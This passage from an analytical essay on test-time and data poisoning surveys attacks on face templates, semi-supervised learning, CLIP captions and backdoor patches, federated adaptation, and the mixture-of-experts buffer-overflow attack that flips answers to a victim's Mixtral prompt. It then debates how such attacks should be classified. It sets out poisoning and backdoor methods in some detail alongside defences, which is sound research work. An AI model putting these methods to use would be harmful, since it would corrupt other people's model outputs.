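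Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares the directions of successive updates. Malicious pictures all move the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine ones tend to move it in more varied directions. The defence detected over 99% of attacks by the second malicious picture, at which point the system accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. It would also reject around 7% of genuine updates, and up to about 14% when the owner starts wearing glasses. They did not test it against an attacker who deliberately varies the direction. Without such a defence, the attacker keeps their access until the owner sets up the template again.

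In these attacks, the model misjudges the attacker's own later input, either a malicious request or their face. Test-time poisoning and attacks on semi-supervised learning can make the model wrong about other people's benign inputs.

### Semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, a developer trains a model on a few labelled examples and many more unlabelled ones. Like some TTA methods, the leading methods use pseudo-labels, but they do so during training and go through the same data many times.

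Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, considered a developer who gathers the unlabelled pictures from the web, where an attacker can upload some. The attacker cannot attach a label to these pictures, so they have to get the model to guess the wrong one. They choose a target picture $x^*$ that they want the model to misclassify, and a picture $x'$ from the labelled set that belongs to the class they want. They then upload the target along with a series of blends of the two:

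$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The model first learns the labelled picture. The nearest blend looks almost the same, so the model soon gives it the same label with high confidence and starts to learn from it. This makes the model more confident about the next blend, and the label passes along the chain until it reaches the target. In one run, this took about 80 passes through the data.

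The chain can break if the blends are too sparse at any point. Carlini poisoned 0.1% of the data and compared eleven ways of spacing the blends. Spacing them evenly worked in four of eight attempts. The best method, which put three times as many blends near the labelled picture as near the target, worked in seven. A method that left very few near the target failed every time, because the label spread only about nine-tenths of the way to the target.

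The attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, which is about 50 pictures for CIFAR-10, and 91% of the time with 0.5%. These figures are averages over three image collections and the three most accurate learning methods. Carlini made only eight attempts in each setting because each model took many hours to train, so the figures for individual settings are rough. A larger experiment with 1,600 models used half the unlabelled data and a shorter training run. The attack succeeded 51% of the time in that experiment, ranging from 25% when the attacker wanted the label "horse" to 85% for "bird" or "cat".

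More accurate learning methods were easier to attack. The attack rarely worked on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini lowered the accuracy of the newer methods by shortening their training and using a smaller model, the attack worked less often on them too. He suggests that better methods extract more information from the unlabelled data, which would include whatever an attacker puts there. Adding labelled examples often made the attack less successful, but not always. When the number of labels rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight for one method but stayed at seven in eight for another.

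The attacker in these tests knew at least one of the labelled pictures. An attacker without that knowledge had to poison 1% of the unlabelled data to succeed about half the time. The other attempts still made the model misclassify the target, but with a label the attacker had not chosen.

An operator would have trouble noticing the attack, since the model remains as accurate as before on everything else. Checking every unlabelled picture by hand would remove the main reason for using them. Carlini reports that one defence, which monitors how predictions change during training, perfectly separated the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, although he calls his defences overall a partial solution. If nobody finds the poison, the target stays misclassified until the developer retrains the model without it.

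It is unclear whether such a chain would work against TTA. A method such as TENT usually takes only one small step on each batch, whereas the label in Carlini's attack took dozens of passes to reach the target.

### Captions in place of labels

Some models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Its training method, contrastive learning, moves the two lists closer together when the picture and caption match and further apart when they don't. To classify a new picture, CLIP can compare it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choose the closest.

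*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) stresses that contrastive learning does not rely on explicit class labels. But when the data include captions, an attacker can write them, and they guide the model much as labels would. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired a target picture with several captions that mentioned the wrong class, for example basketball. If they had used only one caption, the model could have brought the representations of the picture and caption together by changing that of the text, which would not help the attacker. Using many captions makes it easier for the model to change how it represents the one picture they share.

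Three poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough to make CLIP give the target the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible ones, 40% of the time. In a collection five times as large, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis compare this with Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning, which had to poison a share of the data about 1,000 times larger. The models and collections differ, so the factor is not exact, but being able to write the captions seems to help the attacker a lot.

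Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to 300 of the 3 million pictures, or 0.01%. The model then assigned the attacker's label to about half of the other pictures with the patch. This kind of backdoor changes the model's features, so a classifier that another developer later builds on those features may inherit it. However, Carlini and Terzis found cases in which CLIP's own classification was vulnerable but a separate classifier trained on its features was not. The poisoning happens during training, and its effects last until someone retrains the model.

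### Adapting on many devices

If each person has a separate adapted model, nobody benefits from what the others' models have learned. Federated learning is a compromise. A server sends a model to many devices, each device updates its copy on its own data, and the server combines the changes:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change from device $i$, which used $n_i$ examples, and $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves in each round. In federated test-time personalization, the devices compute their changes by adapting to unlabelled inputs. The attacker's inputs never share a batch with anyone else's, but the changes they cause can reach other devices through the average.

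*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an attack that builds on the one by Su and colleagues. The attacker sees the shared model each time the server sends it out, but not the other devices' data or updates. The attacker predicts the next shared model by assuming that the other devices will keep changing it much as they did in recent rounds, and corrects the prediction when the real model arrives. The attacker designs poisoned pictures to suit the predicted model, while keeping their features close to normal.

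In the main experiment, five of ten devices were malicious, and half of the pictures on each of those five were poisoned. The table gives the benign devices' accuracy at the highest level of corruption. "Separate" means the devices adapted without combining their changes, and "shared" means the server averaged those changes.

| Collection and method | Separate, no attack | Separate, attack | Shared, no attack | Shared, attack |
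|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 81.08% | 80.97% | 81.19% | 77.95% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.78% | 78.45% | 81.61% | 74.82% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 68.59% | 67.18% | 68.13% | 55.15% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 66.24% | 61.73% | 65.94% | 50.67% |

In the second column, benign devices that share nothing lost up to 4.5 points when others were under attack, even though no poison could reach them. Iftee and colleagues do not explain this. The benign devices may have had different test pictures in the two cases, but that effect seems too small to explain the whole loss, because a frozen model's accuracy changed by only about one point. The fairest estimate of the harm from sharing is therefore the difference between the two columns with an attack, which is about 12 points for TENT and 11 for CoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, and between 3 and 4 points for both on CIFAR-10-C.

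A frozen model classified 54.28% of the CIFAR-100-C pictures correctly without an attack. The poison therefore removed almost all the benefit of adapting with TENT and made CoTTA less accurate than not adapting. On CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen model's accuracy was 56.51%, adapting still improved accuracy considerably despite the poison.

The older attacks' results fit with what each attack targets. The attack by Wu and colleagues, which relies on a shared batch, left the benign devices' accuracy at 81.03% on CIFAR-10-C with TENT, almost the same as without an attack. The attack by Cong and colleagues, which aims at lasting damage, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100-C to 56.86%, nearly as low as the new attack did, so the new attack's extra steps made only a small difference on that dataset.

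Iftee and colleagues' main results depend on an attacker who controls half the devices, although they describe an attacker with a single device and write that even one compromised device causes a noticeable drop. Under the averaging formula, the shared model receives a tenth of one device's change if ten devices are equally active, and a ten-thousandth if 10,000 are. A large service would therefore heavily dilute a lone attacker's influence unless the attacker could register many devices.

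Someone who fully controls a device could also send the server any change they like without using poisoned pictures. Poisoned pictures make more sense for an attacker who wants the change to look ordinary, which is why the attack keeps each change within a size limit.

The damage carries over into the next round, because every device starts that round from the shared model. Iftee and colleagues did not measure how quickly the model would recover if the malicious devices left.

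### Language models that share space within a batch

Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception to the rule that one person's input cannot change a frozen model's answer to another. Many large language models use this design, in which a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For a token $z$, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MoE}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

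where $e_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is the weight the model gives it, which is zero for most experts. This saves computation. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion of them for any one token.

If too many tokens go to the same expert, the others sit idle. Some systems therefore limit the number of tokens that each expert may process in a batch:

$$B_e = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{kCBT}{n}\right)$$

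Here $B$ is the number of inputs in the batch, $T$ the number of tokens in each, $k$ the number of experts per token, $n$ the number of experts and $C$ the amount of slack. When an expert is full, the system drops any further tokens meant for it or sends them to a different expert. A dropped token skips the expert and goes on to the next layer.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this limit. Suppose two users each submit two tokens, all four tokens should go to the same expert, and the expert has room for two. If the system assigns tokens in order, the first user's tokens fill the expert, and the expert doesn't process the second user's tokens. The second user may then get a different answer, even though neither their input nor the model's parameters have changed.

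Hayes and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Mixtral with a prompt that asked for the sum of 1 and 1. The victim's prompt came last in a batch of eight, each 12 tokens long, and the attacker wrote the other seven. The attacker could see the scores the model gave to possible next tokens but did not need its parameters. They repeatedly replaced a few of their own tokens at random, keeping each change that made the victim's correct answer less likely relative to the highest-scoring wrong one.

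At the start, the attacker's tokens filled 37 of the 38 places at one expert, and the victim's prompt had the last one. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38, and the model's most likely answer to the victim's prompt had changed from "2" to "1". The two answers had started with similar probabilities, about 26% and 20%, so a small change was enough to swap their order.

This is weak evidence of a practical threat, and Hayes and colleagues call their setup a "toy experimental setting". Mixtral does not limit its experts by default, so they added the limit themselves, and they expected one this tight to harm answers to longer prompts. The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, but failed at 50% and above. It also failed when the victim's prompt came first. When the researchers put the same malicious prompts in a batch with two other sums, the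 model got one of the sums wrong. That test is too small to show whether an attacker could prepare the prompts without knowing the victim's.

In a second experiment, the attacker could see the model's internals and tried to keep the victim's tokens out of one particular expert. This expert had room for 20 tokens and was processing six of the victim's 12. Within 28 rounds, the attacker had displaced all six.

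The effect lasts for only one batch because the experts start each batch empty, so the attacker has to get into the same batch as the victim each time, as with an attack on test-time batch normalization. The defence is also easier than in TTA. Removing the limit on each expert stops the attack completely but takes more memory and computation. An operator who wants to keep the limit can raise it or shuffle the order of the inputs, and each of these measures made the random search fail. For sensitive questions, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating any significant difference between the two answers.

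## Is this a third kind of attack, or poisoning under another name?

Whether this is a third kind of attack depends on which part of the model it changes. If it changes only the statistics that the model recomputes for each batch, its effect ends with that batch, and it fits neither evasion nor data poisoning well. If it changes parameters that the model keeps, it looks like data poisoning, except that it happens after release.

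Researchers have not settled on one name. Iftee and colleagues use "test-time poisoning" for both kinds. Nguyen and Nguyen prefer "adversarial attacks", a term more common in work on evasion, and stress that the attacks produce backdoor-like behaviour in a clean model without touching its training. The name can matter in practice, since an operator who thinks of the attack as ordinary poisoning may search the original training set, which contains no poison.

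### The case for a third kind

Wu and colleagues say that their attack gives adversaries "an entirely new capability" compared with standard machine learning. Their best argument is that the model learns differently under test-time adaptation (TTA). Standard machine learning is inductive, meaning that the developer finds a general rule from training data and then applies it to each new input. TTA is transductive because the system uses the inputs it has to classify to work out its answers to them.

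The usual definitions of evasion and data poisoning assume an inductive system, where a poisoner acts before the rule is finished and an evasion attacker acts afterwards. In a transductive system, the rule is not finished until the attacker's input has arrived, so that input helps form the rule and is also one of the inputs to classify. Wu and colleagues expect other transductive methods to carry similar risks.

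Su and colleagues identify another difference from evasion. An attacker who does not know a frozen model's parameters can send it many slightly different queries and learn from the answers, because they all come from the same model. An adapting model changes with each query, so this kind of search no longer works properly.

The ability to make a model misclassify inputs that nobody has altered is new only in comparison with attacks on a frozen model. Attackers could already make a spam filter block other people's legitimate email if it retrained on incoming mail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that data poisoning can also cause such errors, but their attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to retrain the model.

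### The case for poisoning

Cong and colleagues describe TTA as continuous fine-tuning of the deployed model. If that is right, the test inputs are training data and corrupting them is poisoning. Su and colleagues also treat the attack as data poisoning. They note that traditional poisoning research assumed that the attacker could see and alter the whole training set at once, but that research on online poisoning had already relaxed this assumption.

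Cong and colleagues nevertheless list five ways in which test-time poisoning differs from the training-time form, and conclude that it is harder:

1. The attacker cannot alter the training set or control the training process.
2. The model usually learns from each input only once, whereas in training it may go through the poison many times.
3. Benign inputs keep changing the model too, which affects how well the poison works.
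4. The attacker has to limit the number of inputs to avoid notice.
5. TTA usually updates only some of the parameters.

The last four differences also apply to some attacks that everyone calls poisoning. The anomaly detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied learned from each point once and kept taking in normal traffic. An attacker poisoning a language model also has reason to use as few documents as possible. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of their network. Only the first difference remains, and it depends on what counts as the training set.

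Test-time poisoning is not always harder than poisoning training data, either. With Cong and colleagues' settings, DUA gives the first picture it receives a weight of about 10% in its running average, whereas each photograph in Koh and Liang's training set was one of 1,800.

### Influence or stage?

If attacks are classified by their influence on learning, an attack with lasting effects on TENT belongs with poisoning. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls an attack causative if it undermines the learning algorithm and exploratory if it does not. A malicious input that changes TENT's scales and shifts is therefore causative, like poisoning.

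Other versions of the taxonomy classify attacks by which data the attacker can manipulate. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), an attack is exploratory, or evasion, if the attacker can manipulate only test data. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) similarly distinguishes attacks on training data from attacks at test time. By this rule, even an attack that permanently ruined a TENT model would be evasion.

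*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes an exploratory attack as one in which the attacker can manipulate only input samples and does not tamper with the model. If the model is frozen, an attacker who manipulates only inputs also meets the second condition, because inputs cannot change the model. With TENT, manipulating the inputs changes the model, so the attack meets the first condition but not the second. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) avoids this conflict by defining data poisoning more broadly to include poisoned samples in the test set.

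Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by stage, defining deployment by where the model is and training by what it is doing. A TENT model in service is in both stages at once, if one accepts entropy as a measure of error and unlabelled inputs as training data. The attack may therefore not belong only with the deployment attacks.

Their examples support calling it poisoning. The examples include the chatbot Tay, which learned from its users in real time, and attacks on network anomaly detectors, which they describe as poisoning of unsupervised models. However, their index has no entry for attacks on models that adapt to test inputs. The only availability attack they link to query access is the energy-latency attack, which slows a system or increases its power use. The scheme has no obvious category for an attacker who submits inputs to make other people's answers wrong.

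### Five attacks compared

The table compares five attacks by the criteria these definitions use. The batch statistics entry follows Wu and colleagues' threat model with test-time batch normalization, and the TENT entry follows Cong and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | When | Who assigns the label | Whose answers change | How long the effect lasts | What the attacker must know |
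|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's evasion attack | An altered input | Deployment | Nobody | The altered input's only | The model never changes | The model's parameters |
| Koh and Liang's data poisoning | Altered training pictures | Before training | The developer's labels stay in place | A chosen, unaltered picture's | Until retraining on clean data | The network, the training data and the target picture |
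| Attack on recomputed batch statistics | Unlabelled inputs | Deployment, in the victim's batch | Nobody | Other inputs' in the same batch | One batch | The current parameters and the other inputs |
| Attack on TENT's scales and shifts | Unlabelled inputs | Deployment, before the victim's input | Nobody, but the model learns from its own predictions | Later inputs' | Until later inputs undo it or the operator resets the model | The adaptation method, and data similar to the training data |
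| Carlini's poisoning of semi-supervised learning | Unlabelled training pictures | Before training | The model | A chosen, unaltered picture's | Until retraining without the poison | The target picture and at least one labelled picture |

The attack on TENT closely resembles the attack on semi-supervised learning. In both, the model learns from unlabelled data that the attacker supplied, which makes its later answers worse. The main difference is whether this happens before or after release, and the case of Tay suggests that the timing should not matter much. It is therefore reasonable to call the attack on TENT data poisoning.

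The attack on batch statistics is harder to classify. The attacker alters test inputs and leaves every stored parameter unchanged, as in evasion, but the model gives the wrong answer on someone else's unaltered input, as in poisoning. If the victim resubmitted the same picture in a clean batch, the attack would not affect the new answer, whereas after an attack on TENT's scales and shifts, the second answer might be wrong too.

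An operator who discovers an attack on a TENT model can repair the model by restoring a saved copy of its parameters. After an attack on batch statistics, there is nothing to restore, and the service has already given the victim a wrong answer.

One malicious picture can change predictions for both its own batch and later ones, because TENT recomputes its statistics for each batch and also updates its parameters. When Wu and colleagues attacked methods of this kind, each trial started with the parameters updated in the previous one. The distinction is therefore between two effects that a single attack can have.

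### Are batch statistics part of the model?

Someone could still call the attack on batch statistics poisoning by treating the statistics as part of the model. Wu and colleagues write the adapted parameters as $\theta^*(X)$, which include the mean and variance of the batch $X$. The prediction for a victim's picture $x_v$ is then

$$f(x_v; \theta^*(X))$$

On this description, each batch produces its own short-lived model, and the attacker's inputs are among the data that model learned from.

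But one can also keep the stored parameters $\theta$ fixed and treat the whole batch as a single input:

$$F(x_v, X; \theta)$$

In this case the model never changes. The attacker alters one part of a large input to change the answer about another part, so the attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test sample that induces misclassification, and this definition does not require the misclassified sample to be the modified one.

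The two formulas describe the same calculation, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong. The second formula is less natural for lasting attacks on TENT, because $X$ would have to include every input since the model's release. It could also describe ordinary training if we treated the training set as an input, but then nothing would count as poisoning.

There is also no sharp boundary between lasting and temporary effects. Suppose that a model mixes each batch's mean into a running mean with weight $w$, and an attacker shifts the mean of one batch by $d$. After $k$ further clean batches, the shift that remains in the running mean is

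$$w(1-w)^k d$$

If $w = 1$, this is test-time batch normalization, and the shift is $d$ for one batch and then zero. If $w = 0.1$, the shift is $0.1d$ at first, $0.09d$ in the next batch and about $0.035d$ after ten clean batches. Over all batches, the shifts add up to $d$ in both cases. A smaller $w$ spreads the same total shift over more people, though each person's share may be too small to change any answers.

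Kloft and Laskov's fixed-weight detector also keeps a running mean, and researchers have long called attacks on such detectors poisoning. Calling an attack poisoning at $w = 0.99$ and a different kind of attack at $w = 1$ would be a little odd. Still, a classification based on lasting effects needs a cut-off, and the point where nothing remains after the batch is a reasonable one.

If a third category is useful, it should probably be defined by whether the attack works because the system computes several people's answers together, rather than by adaptation or missing labels. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona changed another person's answer this way in a mixture-of-experts model that does not adapt. The attack on batch statistics works for the same reason. This definition would include both attacks and leave lasting attacks on TENT under poisoning.

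### Three senses of "unlabelled"

Wu and colleagues say their attack differs from data poisoning partly because it needs only unlabelled test data. "Unlabelled" could mean three things here.

It could mean that the attacker supplies no labels, but that is equally true of clean-label poisoning.

"Unlabelled" could mean that no person labels the data, so the model has to rely on its own predictions, which helps an attacker. In the low-entropy attack by Su and colleagues, the model confidently assigns a poisoned picture to the wrong class and then trains on that wrong label. An honest person's label would correct the mistake. Semi-supervised learning has the same weakness, so this sense of the word does not separate test-time attacks from poisoning. It also does not describe test-time batch normalization, which uses no labels, including the model's own.

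Finally, it could mean that the attacker needs no labels to compute the attack. This is often false:

- The targeted attack by Wu and colleagues needs only the wrong label that the attacker has chosen, but their indiscriminate and stealthy attacks use the true labels of other people's inputs.
- Su and colleagues use the true labels of the attacker's own pictures, which the attacker can easily find out.
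- Cong and colleagues need no labels to maximize entropy, but they first have to train a surrogate classifier on labelled pictures. Only their attack on DUA needs no labels at any point.

Needing to know the labels of other people's inputs seems like a serious obstacle for an attacker. If 20 inputs in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C are malicious, the attacker would have to label the other 180 pictures, each of which could belong to any of 1,000 classes. The attacker could use the model's own predictions instead, but nearly half of these are wrong even without an attack.

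An attacker who lacks the true labels can probably use the model's predictions instead. An indiscriminate attacker gains nothing from pictures that the model already gets wrong, and for the pictures it gets right, the prediction is the true label. Using predictions would therefore waste some effort but would not make the attack impossible. For a stealthy attack, predictions may be good enough, since the attacker mainly wants the other answers to stay the same. Nguyen and Nguyen similarly compare the model's predictions with and without the attack.

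### Is the attack easier to deploy?

Wu and colleagues say their attack is "easier to deploy" than data poisoning because it needs access only to unlabelled test data. Uploading a picture to a public service is easier than breaking into a developer's database, but many poisoners never have to break in, and the attacker Wu and colleagues describe needs much more than the ability to upload pictures.

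That attacker has to know the model's current parameters and read the other inputs in the batch. They cannot finish designing the malicious pictures until they have seen those inputs, and they must then run up to 500 optimization steps before the service processes the batch. An insider might manage this at a company that collects pictures and classifies them overnight, but it would be much harder at a service that answers within a second.

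The users who corrupted the chatbot Tay needed only to talk to it. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages for a language model to learn from doesn't need to know the model's parameters or what its users will later ask. The attack on batch statistics requires more knowledge than either of these. In this respect it is closer to Koh and Liang's poisoning attack, which also assumed a very well-informed attacker.

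The attacker may also need to control a large share of the batch. Wu and colleagues needed about 64 malicious inputs out of 200 to succeed almost every time on CIFAR-10-C. They acknowledge that assuming control of 32% of the batch seems strong compared with conventional poisoning, but argue that operators might not be monitoring test data.

This reply is plausible for some services, but training data can be hard to monitor too. Cong and colleagues point out that training sets collected from the internet are too large to check for poison by hand. Su and colleagues expect that repeatedly querying a deployed model could easily trigger an alert. Operators of different services are likely to differ in which data they watch more closely.

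The attacks also differ in how much work they take over time. An attacker who relies on batch statistics has to get inputs into a new batch for every victim, whereas a poisoned training set can affect everyone who uses the model until the developer retrains it. But a test-time attacker gets results at once, and doesn't have to guess when the developer will next collect data or hope that their contribution gets through the filters.

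The two later attacks need less access than the original, but Cong and colleagues' attacker cannot choose whose answer to change, and Nguyen and Nguyen's has to get a trigger into the victim's picture. "Easier to deploy" describes these attacks better than it describes the original. None of the three lets someone who can only upload pictures choose the model's answer to another person's unaltered picture.
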